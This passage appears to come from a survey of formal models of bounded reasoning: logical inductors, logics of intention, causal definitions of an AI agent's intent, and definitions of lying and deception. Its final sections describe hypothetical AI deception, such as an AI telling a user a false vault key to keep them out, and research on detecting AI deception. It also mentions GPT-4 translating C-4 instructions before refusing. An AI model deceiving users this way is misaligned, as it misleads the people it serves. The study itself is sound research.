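A trader that buys one share of each pays 80 cents. In every open world, exactly one of the two shares is worth $1, so the trader gains 20 cents. If the prices added up to $1.10, the trader could gain 10 cents by selling one share of each. The same strategy works even with sentences that nobody can ever prove. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, PA proves "A or C" but neither A nor C. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of C at 30 cents, paying $5. Once the theorem-prover lists "A or C", these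 shares are worth at least $10 in every open world.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. The first part of their algorithm sets prices against a single trader, given that trader's strategy for the day. The proof uses an adjustment that raises the price of everything the trader would buy and lowers the price of everything it would sell, while keeping prices between $0 and $1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world. The algorithm searches by brute force for prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so its total gain stays below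 $1.

This step requires continuity. Some sentences are true exactly when their own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought such a sentence below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more would trade at every possible price. A continuous trader must shift gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither.

The second part of the algorithm gives a trader a budget. It scales down any trade that could take the trader's losses beyond a fixed limit in some open world, and stops the trader once its losses reach that limit.

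The third part combines all efficient traders into one. A program can list them by going through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. On day n, the combined trader includes the first n traders on the list, each with every whole-dollar budget. It gives the kth trader with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, which keeps its total losses to at most $2. If any efficient trader exploits the market, the combined trader receives a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and so exploits the market too. But the algorithm sets each day's prices so that the combined trader never gains more than $1, which means that no efficient trader can exploit the market.

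### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues derive all the main properties of logical inductors from the criterion, usually by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the property. For example, every price must eventually settle, because if the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices are also coherent. Theorems have a limiting price of $1, and a sentence never has a higher limiting price than any sentence it provably entails.

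Demski had already given a computable method with coherent limits in 2012. The more striking property of logical inductors is that they can anticipate proofs. Suppose a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, whose proofs may be extremely long. The price of Aₙ on day n then approaches $1 as n grows. If it kept dropping below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and gain at least 10 cents. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general. Proving it for input n may require running the program for a very long time. The inductor eventually expects each new output to be 0, 1 or 2 long before the theorem-prover can confirm it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

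Some sequences of sentences have no pattern that an efficient trader could use. For example, the nth sentence might state that a certain digit of π is a 7, with the positions increasing so fast that nobody can compute the digits in time. Suppose a tenth of these sentences are true, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different proportion. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. The inductor also learns how sentences are related before it can determine which are true. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, its prices for each new group come to add up to about $3.

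Logical inductors are well calibrated in a limited sense. Among the sentences in an efficiently listed sequence that an inductor gives a probability near 80 per cent, the proportion that are true settles near 80 per cent, if it settles at all. It may not settle if, for example, the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block is entirely true or entirely false depending on whether a different remote digit of π is even. The right probability for each sentence is about 50 per cent, yet after a long block of truths the inductor will look badly calibrated. Calibration is also easy to fake, since a forecaster can improve its average by assigning 80 per cent to some sentences it is sure of. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result. When the inductor can find out whether earlier sentences in a sequence were true before it assigns a probability to the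 next one, no efficient method can find a lasting bias in its probabilities.

An inductor's prices are the output of a program, so it can price sentences about its own prices. It learns to price these accurately, even when they are paradoxical. Suppose that, for each day n, a sentence is true exactly when its price on that day is below 80 cents. As n grows, the day-n price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on, and the sentence looks about 80 per cent likely to be true. The inductor also learns to set today's price equal to the price it expects to set later. If it expected to raise a price tomorrow, a trader could buy today and sell at a profit.

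### Whether equivalent sentences can have different prices

On any given day, a logical inductor can give different prices to sentences that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that compares A with not-not-A, buys whichever is cheaper and sells the other, without interpreting A. The vault example is less trivial. Suppose the language includes a name for the key, and on some day a share in "the key is the smaller prime factor of 8051" costs 95 cents while a share in "the key is 83" costs 25 cents. A trader sells one share of the first and buys one of the second, which leaves it with 70 cents in cash. The table shows what its position is worth in each kind of world.

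| "The key is the smaller prime factor of 8051" | "The key is 83" | Value of the position | Open after the theorem-prover lists the factors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | +70 cents | yes |
| true | false | −30 cents | no |
| false | true | +$1.70 | no |
| false | false | +70 cents | yes |

Before the theorem-prover has established the factors, the trade could lose 30 cents. Afterwards the two shares have the same value in every open world, so the trader has a guaranteed profit of 70 cents. If the prices stayed apart, the trader could repeat the trade forever, so the prices must converge. More generally, if a program can quickly list pairs of provably equivalent sentences, the difference between the nth pair's prices on day n approaches zero as n grows. This can happen long before the theorem-prover confirms that each pair is equivalent.

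A logical inductor is therefore hyperintensional in the same way as an agent with an unfinished calculation. It is a poorer model of agents that, like the two job applicants, know two claims are equivalent and still treat them differently. A trader can easily list pairs of sentences about succeeding and not failing, so an inductor that kept pricing the two sentences in each pair differently would lose money without limit. In people, the framing effect may persist. An inductor also cannot represent a lasting difference that is not a mistake, as in the example of Mary's ice cream and John's chips.

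Even in the limit, though, only *provably* equivalent sentences must have the same price. If PA is consistent, then "PA is consistent" is a mathematical truth, and on the usual view it is true in every possible world, just as "1 + 1 = 2" is. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that a sentence the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between $0 and $1. An inductor that uses PA comes to assign high prices to claims that a particular search for a contradiction will fail, but its limiting price for "PA is consistent" stays below $1. So some necessarily equivalent sentences have different limiting prices. Tarski's theorem makes this unavoidable. A coherent limit that treated all necessary truths alike would give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, so arithmetic could not define it. But arithmetic can define anything that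 a program computes in the limit, including an inductor's limiting prices.

### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees concern the long run and place no limit on the prices for any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days. We could set every price on day 23 to zero, including that of "1 + 1 = 2", and still have a logical inductor. So the criterion does not constrain the price of "the key is 83" on the day the agent has to open the vault.

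We cannot even calculate in advance how long to wait. Suppose a computable function gave, for every theorem and any chosen level below $1, a day after which the theorem's price would stay above that level. We could then decide whether a given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the sentence is a theorem, we would find a proof. If it is not, its limiting price is below $1, so we would eventually see its price below some level after the day from which a theorem's price would stay above it. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, so no such function exists. Mercier and colleagues raise a similar objection to probabilities computable only in the limit. Statisticians often rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they also have estimates of how quickly the errors shrink. Without such estimates, the limit is of little use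 to anyone who must stop after a finite time.

The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Every day it simulates a growing collection of traders and searches through possible price lists until one works. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations. Nobody can run Solomonoff's method, but practical machine learning often uses its basic idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues hope logical induction will inspire usable methods in the same way. Heuristic estimators, which predict a computation's result from its structure, are a separate attempt at a practical method.

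Finally, a logical inductor follows a fixed schedule of theorems and traders, with no way to direct it toward evidence about one sentence, whereas an agent at the vault should concentrate on factoring 8051. In the comments on Yuan's post, Corfield objects that logical induction leaves out how mathematicians reach a reasoned belief in a particular conjecture, often by noticing an analogy. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replies that an inductor will learn from an analogy if a program can efficiently list pairs of corresponding sentences that are usually both true or both false. Mike Shulman doubts that many of the analogies mathematicians use can be written in this form, and Benson-Tilsen agrees. Thurston's conjecture illustrates the difficulty, because it changed experts' minds about one statement rather than an endless list of similar ones.

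### From prices to decisions

Graded confidence in unproved claims matters most when an agent has to act before a proof is available. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of two programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's source code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and two FairBots do cooperate. But if a FairBot with a limited search finds no proof in time, it cannot treat an unfamiliar opponent as probably cooperative. A logical inductor could assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and adjust it as the theorem-prover works.

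An agent cannot decide what to do from probabilities alone. The agent at the vault might have to choose between trying 83 now, at the risk of locking the keypad, and spending another minute on division. Elga and Rayo's model of Watson treats thinking as one of the options, but logical induction does not include options or rewards.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to decisions. Its agents face a long series of decision problems and receive a reward after each choice. The theory replaces traders with efficiently computable hypotheses, each of which consists of a recommended option and an estimate of its reward. Roughly, a rational agent must keep testing hypotheses whose estimates exceed the reward it otherwise expects, and follow those whose recommendations yield at least the estimated reward. Provided the digits of π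 look random to them, such agents learn to value at about 10 cents a ticket that pays $1 if a remote digit is 7. They would therefore come to prefer the ticket to a guaranteed 5 cents.

The theory also applies when other players' behaviour depends on predictions of what the agent will do. In some of these cases a logically omniscient agent runs into contradictions, because it would have to know its own choice while still making it. One theorem concerns which strategies several such agents can settle on when they play against one another. But the theory's guarantees, like those of logical induction, hold only over a long series of decisions, so they don't cover an agent that has a single attempt at a vault.

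## Goals and intentions that do not extend to every consequence

A patient goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled, believing that the drilling will hurt. He does not intend to be in pain, and his plan would still succeed if the drilling were painless. The case comes from *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990), which became the standard reference for formal logics of belief, desire and intention. It illustrates the side-effect problem. A theory of intention should not imply that people intend every consequence they foresee.

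The obvious way to model goals is to reuse Hintikka's clause for belief. As the survey page *Pro-attitudes* describes it, each "goal world" is one way things might be if the agent's goals were realised, and the agent has a goal if it holds in all of these worlds. Goals are then closed under consequence, by the same proofs as for belief. If the patient is in pain in every world where the dentist fills the tooth, a patient who has the goal of getting the tooth filled also has the goal of being in pain.

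Closure is harder to defend for intention than for belief. One can say that an agent implicitly believes the consequences of its beliefs, or ought to accept them once someone shows it the proof. But the patient has already concluded that he will be in pain, and he is under no pressure to intend it. In an example from Beddor and Goldstein's *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* (2023), the police intend to arrest whoever committed the murder, but they do not intend for there to have been a murder. More reasoning would not change this, because they have no control over whether the murder happened.

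But a theory can't simply drop closure, because intention has to extend to the means an agent thinks necessary, though not to side effects it is just as sure of. In Beddor and Goldstein's main example, Carol intends to get drunk and is certain that she must buy alcohol first and that she will have a hangover afterwards. She can rationally lack any intention to have the hangover, but it would be incoherent for her to intend to get drunk and not intend to buy alcohol.

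### Persistent goals and separate intentions

In Cohen and Levesque's logic, a world is a whole course of events through time. An agent believes whatever is true in every course of events compatible with its beliefs, and chooses whatever is true in every course it has selected from these. A dental patient selects courses in which he gets a filling. Since he believes all of them include pain, he also chooses pain.

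Choosing is therefore not yet intending. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition of a persistent goal, on which intention depends. A is a persistent goal for an agent if and only if:

1. the agent chooses that A be true later,
2. the agent believes that A is false now, and
3. the agent will not give up this choice before it comes to believe that A is true or that A will never be true.

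Suppose the patient learns in the waiting room that the dentist may offer an anaesthetic. He no longer selects only courses of events that include pain, although he thinks pain is still possible. This violates the third condition, so pain was never one of his persistent goals.

Creel and colleagues concede that theories of this kind avoid side effects "for the wrong reasons". If nobody mentions an anaesthetic and the patient goes through with the treatment, he keeps choosing pain until the drill hurts, and so meets all three conditions for having pain as a goal. But whether he has that goal when he sits down in the waiting room shouldn't depend on what the receptionist tells him later. The definition also depends only on whether A is true in various sets of worlds, so it treats necessarily equivalent goals alike.

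The second condition rightly prevents agents from having the goal that 8051 = 83 × 97, since every agent in the model already believes it. But Munindar Singh noticed that the condition also prevents an agent from intentionally doing the same thing twice in a row, because the agent cannot have the goal of having done what it has just done. Creel and colleagues answer by tying each action to a particular outcome, so that a lumberjack who swings the axe twice intends a deeper cut the second time.

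*A Representationalist Theory of Intention* (Konolige and Pollack, 1993) gives up the Hintikka-style clause for intention and represents each intention separately, as a set of worlds. The agent intends A only if the set of worlds where A is true is itself on the agent's list. The worlds where the patient is in pain include many where he never sees a dentist, so they form a different and larger set, which need not be on the list. The agent therefore need not intend side effects, whatever happens later. On its own, this condition also blocks consequences that we want to keep, since someone could intend to ski at Zermatt and Chamonix without intending to ski at Chamonix. Intention is also still closed under equivalence, because necessarily equivalent claims correspond to the same set.

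### Intentions as solutions to a decision problem

Beddor and Goldstein ask what else Hintikka's clause needs. Let Con be the set of worlds in which everything the agent intends comes about. If all of these worlds must be compatible with the agent's beliefs, then Carol buys alcohol in every Con-world, and the account correctly implies that she intends to buy it. But she also has a hangover in every Con-world, so the account implies that she intends that too. Worse, anyone who believes that the Western Roman Empire fell in 476 would intend that it did. If only *some* Con-worlds must be compatible with her beliefs, Carol does not have to intend the hangover, but she does not have to intend to buy alcohol either.

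They keep the stronger requirement and add a condition based on the agent's decision problem, the practical question it is settling when it forms an intention. They model this question as a partition of worlds, as question-based theories of belief do, with each cell representing a course of action the agent is considering. Carol's decision problem has four cells: buy and drink, buy and not drink, drink without buying, and neither. An agent intends A if and only if A is true in every Con-world and [A] is made up of whole cells of the decision problem. "Carol drinks" and "Carol buys alcohol" each cover two whole cells. "Carol has a hangover" is true in some but not all worlds within a cell, so she does not intend it.

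Beddor and Goldstein require that the options in a decision problem be things the agent thinks might be under its control, which excludes the fall of Rome. A decision problem that includes an option must also include anything the agent thinks is a necessary means to it. They impose no such rule for side effects, because thinking about options takes effort and thinking about side effects doesn't help the agent reach its goal. Carol, for example, is more likely to end up drunk if she thinks about buying alcohol, but not if she thinks about the hangover.

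But a more reflective Carol might think about the hangover, hesitate, and drink anyway. One of her options would then be to buy alcohol, drink it and have a hangover, and she would count as intending all three. Beddor and Goldstein suggest building the decision problem only from acts that the agent believes will help bring about what she wants overall. This gives the right answer, that Carol does not intend the hangover, but it relies mostly on her beliefs about cause and effect to separate means from side effects.

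Their first definition also has trouble with conjunctions. If the decision problem's only cells are "Ana skis at both resorts" and "she does not ski at both", Ana can intend to ski at both without intending to ski at Chamonix. They therefore revise the definition so that an agent intends A only if the decision problem includes every yes-or-no question raised by a basic sentence in A. An agent then intends "A and C" exactly when it intends both A and C. The revision also allows an agent to intend one sentence without intending a necessarily equivalent one, if the second contains a basic sentence that is irrelevant to the decision. But if two basic sentences are true in the same worlds, an agent cannot intend one without the other, because they raise the same yes-or-no question.

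### Equivalent outcomes that an agent does not intend

In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Daniil Khaitovich and Aybüke Özgün argue that even this remaining closure is too strong. In their example, a patient with a severe dental disease will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50 per cent chance of losing them with it. He agrees to treatment, intending to save his teeth with a 50 per cent chance, but he does not intend to lose them with a 50 per cent chance. He knows that the two descriptions are equivalent, so ignorance cannot explain the difference. Khaitovich and Özgün explain it by what the patient controls, since he can reduce the risk to 50 per cent but can do nothing about the remaining risk.

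In another of their cases, a ticket clerk has a pile of 48 tickets, one for each hour at each of two platforms. A customer asks for train (2;13), and the clerk knows that it leaves platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk intends to hand over the ticket with that number, but is not trying to give the customer a 13:00 departure or a particular platform. If each ticket is a cell, "the ticket is for platform 2" covers 24 whole cells, so Beddor and Goldstein's account implies that the clerk intends the ticket to be for platform 2.

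The teeth case is the more convincing of the two, though Williamson's suspicion of such examples is somewhat justified here. "He intends to lose his teeth with a 50 per cent chance" may sound false only because it suggests that he would like to lose them. It is also hard to think of anything the patient would do differently if he had one intention and not the other. With either intention, he would accept a treatment with better odds if offered one.

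To separate the two intentions, Khaitovich and Özgün stop identifying decision problems with partitions. Their model has a set of problems with no internal structure. Any two problems a and b can be combined into a larger problem a ⊕ b, of which both are parts. A function s assigns to each basic sentence the problems it would at least partly solve, and whatever partly solves a problem also partly solves any larger problem containing it. For compound sentences, A and not-A bear on the same problems, and "A and C" and "A or C" bear on a problem only if A and C both do. If R(w) is the set of worlds where the agent's intentions at w are satisfied, and f(w) is the problem it is solving there, then the agent intends A at w if and only if:

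1. A is true in every world in R(w), and
2. f(w) is in s(A).

A model with a single world w is enough to refute closure under equivalence. Let p and q both be true at w, which makes them necessarily equivalent in this model. Let a, b and c be problems, where c = a ⊕ b and neither a nor b is part of the other. Suppose p partly solves a and c, while q partly solves b and c. An agent solving a intends p, because p is true in the only world and partly solves a. It does not intend q, because q does not partly solve a. An agent solving c would intend both.

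A restricted closure principle still holds. If an agent intends C, and C necessarily implies A, then the agent also intends A, provided that A is a partial solution to its decision problem. Rational intentions are also still consistent, and a rational agent intends a conjunction if and only if it intends each conjunct.

By the rules for compound sentences, a sentence bears on a problem exactly when all of its basic sentences do. The second condition therefore works like an awareness set built from basic sentences, and is just as flexible. The modeller must treat "he keeps his teeth with a 50 per cent chance" and "he loses them with a 50 per cent chance" as separate basic sentences and decide that only the first bears on the patient's problem, because the logic does not determine this. The explanation in terms of control is informal, and Khaitovich and Özgün leave a formal account of control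 for future work.

The restricted principle is also too strong for the agent at the vault. Suppose it has ruled out the first 20 primes and is deciding whether to type 73, 79, 83 or 89. It intends to type the smaller prime factor of 8051, which necessarily means typing 83, and typing 83 is one of the options it is considering. On this account and on Beddor and Goldstein's, it therefore already intends to type 83, even though it doesn't know which number to type. Decision problems explain why agents do not intend some consequences they foresee, but not why they do not intend consequences they have yet to work out.

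### What the agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed

Logics of intention usually take as given which worlds satisfy an agent's intentions, but nobody can simply read these off a trained AI system. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by the agent's reasons for choosing its action. Informally, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would not burn the garage, so he intends to get the money. He would still burn it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

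The formal version uses a causal model, a diagram of variables with a rule that determines each one from its causes. The variables include the agent's decision and its utility. Let π be the policy the agent follows and π̂ an alternative. Fixing a set of outcomes Y means holding them at the values they would take under π. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes in Y if, for some π̂,

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with Y fixed,

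and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The last clause stops side effects from being counted along with real reasons. A similar clause covers the circumstances in which the outcomes are fixed. A recommendation algorithm therefore doesn't intend a user to keep watching when the user has fallen asleep with the app on, since that would have happened whatever it recommended.

Carol's case shows how the definition applies to means and side effects. Suppose she assigns a value of 10 to getting drunk, −4 to a hangover and −1 to going to buy alcohol. Her plan is then worth 5.

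| What we guarantee | Her best alternative | Its value | Does she intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stay sober | 0 | – |
| There is alcohol in the house | Drink without going to the shop | 6 | yes |
| She gets drunk | Stay at home | 6 | yes |
| She has a hangover | Stay sober | −4 | no |

These verdicts are the same whether or not Carol has thought about the hangover. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram contains a path from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

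Equivalent outcomes are harder to handle. In Roderick Chisholm's example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car out of nervousness and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Only one death occurs, but Louis's model of the situation treats the uncle and the pedestrian as different people, so it has a separate variable for each one's death. He therefore does not intend the death he causes. The definition gets this right because it uses the agent's beliefs about causes rather than the facts.

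The dental patient has no such false belief. If his model has a single variable for his chances of keeping his teeth, "50 per cent chance of keeping them" and "50 per cent chance of losing them" are the same value of it, and he intends both or neither. We could instead use two variables. If the treatment affects the chance of keeping his teeth, which affects both his utility and the chance of losing them, he intends only the chance of keeping them. If the treatment affects the chance of losing them, which affects the chance of keeping them and so his utility, he intends both. But neither chance causes the other, so the case gives us no basis for choosing between these diagrams. In the first diagram, we would also have to test whether he intends the chance of losing his teeth by supposing that this chance is 50 per cent while his chance of keeping them is zero, which is true in no possible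 world.

Since researchers usually can't inspect an AI system's causal model, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test: an agent intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour when that outcome is guaranteed. The two definitions agree for an agent that chooses the best policy under every such change and switches only when it strictly gains. In CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, one trained agent kept running to the end even when researchers guaranteed it the coin by putting the coin directly in front of it. By this test, it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its behaviour.

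An experimenter usually has to fix the outcome for a language model by describing it in the prompt. When a user asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 intended for an ambulance to come. But they also report a case where the test fails. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn to make explosives, but more plausibly the added sentence revealed what the text was about. A sentence stating that an outcome is certain can also give the model other information, so two equivalent descriptions of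 the outcome could produce different results.

### Utilities over worlds and over propositions

The smaller prime factor of 8051 is 83, so anything that guarantees an agent will print that factor also guarantees it will print 83. We therefore can't separate the two goals by what would guarantee them. We also can't separate them with a utility function that assigns a number to each possible world. If every world where the agent prints the smaller prime factor gets 1 and every other world gets 0, the function is the same as that of an agent that wants to print 83.

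The two goals still lead to different behaviour when an agent has limited time to compute. A program built to print 83 does so immediately, while one built to print the smaller factor has to find it first. If the second program makes a division error and concludes that the factor is 89, it prints 89. A utility function over worlds can still specify what counts as success, but, like implicit belief, it cannot be used to predict what an agent will do before the agent finishes calculating.

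*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) argues for dropping utilities over worlds for other reasons. Its target is a view Demski calls "reductive utility", on which worlds are complete physical descriptions of the universe and a rational agent's preferences are a computable function from worlds to numbers. One problem is that people care about things like beauty and consciousness, so the function would have to find these in a description in terms of quarks. Another is that some simple preferences are not computable. For example, an agent might get a utility of 10 if it presses a button on some day and −10 if it never does. A program can evaluate a world by checking each day for a press, but if there is none, it searches forever and never returns −10.

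Demski's alternative starts from a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which assigns probabilities and utilities directly to events and doesn't assume that there are any complete worlds. An event's utility must be the average of the utilities of its parts, weighted by probability:

U(A) = [Pr(A and C) × U(A and C) + Pr(A and not-C) × U(A and not-C)] / Pr(A)

The agent with the button no longer has to evaluate an infinite future. Suppose it assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to pressing it on the second, and so on. Its expected value is then 5 − 5 = 0. If the first day passes without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3, and the expected value falls to about −3.3. The agent can see that pressing the button immediately is worth 10.

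Utilities of this kind can separate the two goals at the vault, although Demski does not discuss such cases. Suppose opening the vault is worth 8 and failing is worth 0. An agent that assigns probability 1/4 to 83 being the smaller factor values typing 83 at 2 and typing the smaller factor at 8. The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms allow this if "83 is the smaller prime factor of 8051" is an event that can have a probability below 1. They still require the agent to treat claims as the same event if the rules for "and", "or" and "not" make them equivalent. Demski's preferred version uses logical induction, which relaxes this requirement too.

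In a review posted below the essay, one critic agrees that preferences should not have to refer to microscopic physics but thinks that Jeffrey and Bolker offer at best a hint of a solution. According to the critic, a full account would have to specify the language of the propositions and how their values change with observation, then prove that such agents behave well. The critic adds that a utility function could also be defined over familiar objects, such as people, from the start. The critic doubts that we need uncomputable preferences, and shows that defining preferences over events does not always make them computable. Suppose someone picks a program at random, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. Anyone can check whether the button is pressed on day n by running the program for n steps, but no program can calculate the probability that the button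 is ever pressed.

Logical induction does not guarantee that the agent will press the button either. Demski notes that when waiting has some benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while still expecting to press it eventually. Its expectations would be coherent, since it never observes anything that refutes them, but its builders might well object. Demski treats this as an alignment problem and leaves open how the builders could give the agent feedback that would prevent it.

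## Lying and deceiving when nobody draws every consequence

On the usual definition, a person lies by telling someone something they believe to be false, so that the other person will believe it. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends on what the speaker believes and intends, not on whether it is true. If a formal definition of lying uses Hintikka's clause for belief, the speaker counts as believing everything that follows from what they know, so the definition can count an honest mistake in arithmetic as a lie.

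### What counts as lying and deceiving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives four traditional conditions for lying. The speaker must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta lies to his guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, when he thinks the comrade is somewhere else. The guards go to the cemetery and find the comrade there.

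A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deceiving someone requires giving them a false belief or keeping them in one. Deception does not require a false statement, or any statement at all. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before.

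Philosophers disagree about what a deceiver must believe. On the traditional definition, the deceiver believes that the claim they get someone to accept is false. Thomas Carson requires only that the deceiver not believe it is true. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. On Carson's definition, Michael has deceived her.

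### Announcements that change what people believe

Dynamic epistemic logic treats an announcement as an action that changes which worlds agents have ruled out. Van Ditmarsch's *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) calls an agent who announces p truthful if it believes p, lying if it believes not-p, and bluffing if it believes neither. The logic does not represent the intention to deceive. A listener who accepts the announcement rules out every world in which the speaker does not believe p, while the speaker's own beliefs do not change.

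The logic works well for lies that depend on the listener's reasoning. In one of van Ditmarsch's examples, Anne has the number 2 and Bill has 3, and each knows only their own number and that the two are consecutive. Anne truthfully says that she does not know Bill's number. Bill then lies and says that he knows hers. Anne reasons that if Bill had 3, he could not tell whether she had 2 or 4. If he had 1, he would know she had either 0 or 2, and her remark would have ruled out 0, because with 0 she would have known his number. She concludes that he has 1, a mistake she would not have made if she had been worse at logic. When she announces that she knows his number, Bill works out that she has 2.

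*The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) reviews other logics, some of which add the intention to deceive. These logics also use belief operators to express what the speaker and listener believe, so the problems below arise in any that interprets those operators by Hintikka's clause.

### Three wrong verdicts at the vault

Van Ditmarsch does not discuss the vault, but the logic applies to it. Suppose an AI knows that the key is the smaller prime factor of 8051, so its only open worlds are w1 and w2, in both of which the key is 83. It divides carelessly, concludes that the key is 89 and tells the user so. In the logic, the AI believes that the key is not 89, because that is true in both open worlds, so its announcement counts as a lie. Requiring an intention to deceive would not change this result, because a sincere speaker also intends the listener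 to believe the statement.

The logic gets related cases wrong too. If the AI thinks the key is 89 and says 83 to keep the user out of the vault, it has lied in the same way as Ibbieta, but its announcement is truthful in the logic. If it stops dividing early and says that it does not know the key, this counts as a lie, because agents in the logic are aware of their own beliefs. The logic also leaves no room for the AI to bluff about arithmetic, since a blind guess at the factors of a number is truthful if it is right and a lie if it is wrong.

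Van Ditmarsch recognises that people sometimes say they believe a claim when their other beliefs imply its negation. Explaining such mistakes requires a theory of bounded rationality, which van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves out.

Now suppose the AI has correctly found 83 but tells the user that the key is 89. The user knows the definition and knows that the AI does too. Van Ditmarsch models three kinds of listener:

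- A credulous listener accepts the announcement, which leaves no open worlds, and so believes everything, including that the key is 83.
- A sceptical listener rejects the announcement because they already believe the opposite.
- A listener who revises their beliefs consistently can come to believe that the key is 89, but only by moving to worlds such as w3 and w4, where the definition is false.

A real user who had not done the division could believe the AI and still accept the definition. The logic rules this out, so it implies that nobody can deceive a user about the key while the user accepts the definition.

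Finally, suppose the user does not know the definition and the AI has a duty to disclose the key. It says, "The key is the smaller prime factor of 8051." This leaves the same worlds open for the user as "The key is 83" would, so in the logic the AI has disclosed the key. The same would be true if the number had 300 digits and nobody could factor it. An AI could therefore meet its duty with a true statement that is useless to the user.

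### Deception without Hintikka's clause

*Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors, defines deception in the kind of causal model used to define intention. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund restate the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023). An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim is false. An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim if:

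1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes the claim, and the claim is false, and
3. S does not believe the claim.

The last condition follows Carson's definition rather than the traditional one. Sahbane and colleagues illustrate all three with a game in which a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. A target wants to attack only if the signaller is weak, but it sees only whether the signaller defends or retreats. The signaller's best policy is to always defend. When the signaller is weak, the target does not attack. It would have acted the same way if it had observed that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller intends the target not to attack, because it would have retreated when weak if it had been guaranteed that the target would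 not attack. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, since it defends whatever it observes.

This definition gives better verdicts in the vault case. The AI that miscalculates says 89, as it would if it had observed that the key was 89, and it would have said something else if it had observed a different key. So it believes what it says and deceives nobody. If an AI knows the key is 83 but says 89 to make the user type it, and the user does, the user has a false belief and the AI has deceived them. If the user hears only the definition of the key and cannot factor the number, they do not act as though they had observed that the key is 83, so the AI has not disclosed it.

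But these verdicts depend on how the agents actually behave. Sahbane and colleagues analyse their games by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is the best response to the other's. A policy assigns an action to each observation, and working out the best action takes no effort in the model. A user who had seen the definition would then type 83 whatever the AI said, so nobody could deceive that user about the key, and stating the definition would be enough to disclose it. An AI with an optimal policy would not miscalculate, so its saying 89 would need another explanation. Assuming optimal behaviour therefore brings back all three distortions.

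The behavioural test also has trouble with equivalent claims. In the model, observing that the key is the smaller prime factor of 8051 is the same as observing that it is 83. A user who types 89 does not act as though they had observed this, so by this test they do not believe that the key is the smaller prime factor, even if they have just accepted that definition. The test also treats a confident guess as a belief. An AI that picks 89 at random acts as though it had observed that the key is 89. It might well have said something else had it observed a different key, in which case it would count as sincere. Carson's condition would count Michael as a deceiver, but for the same reason this test might not.

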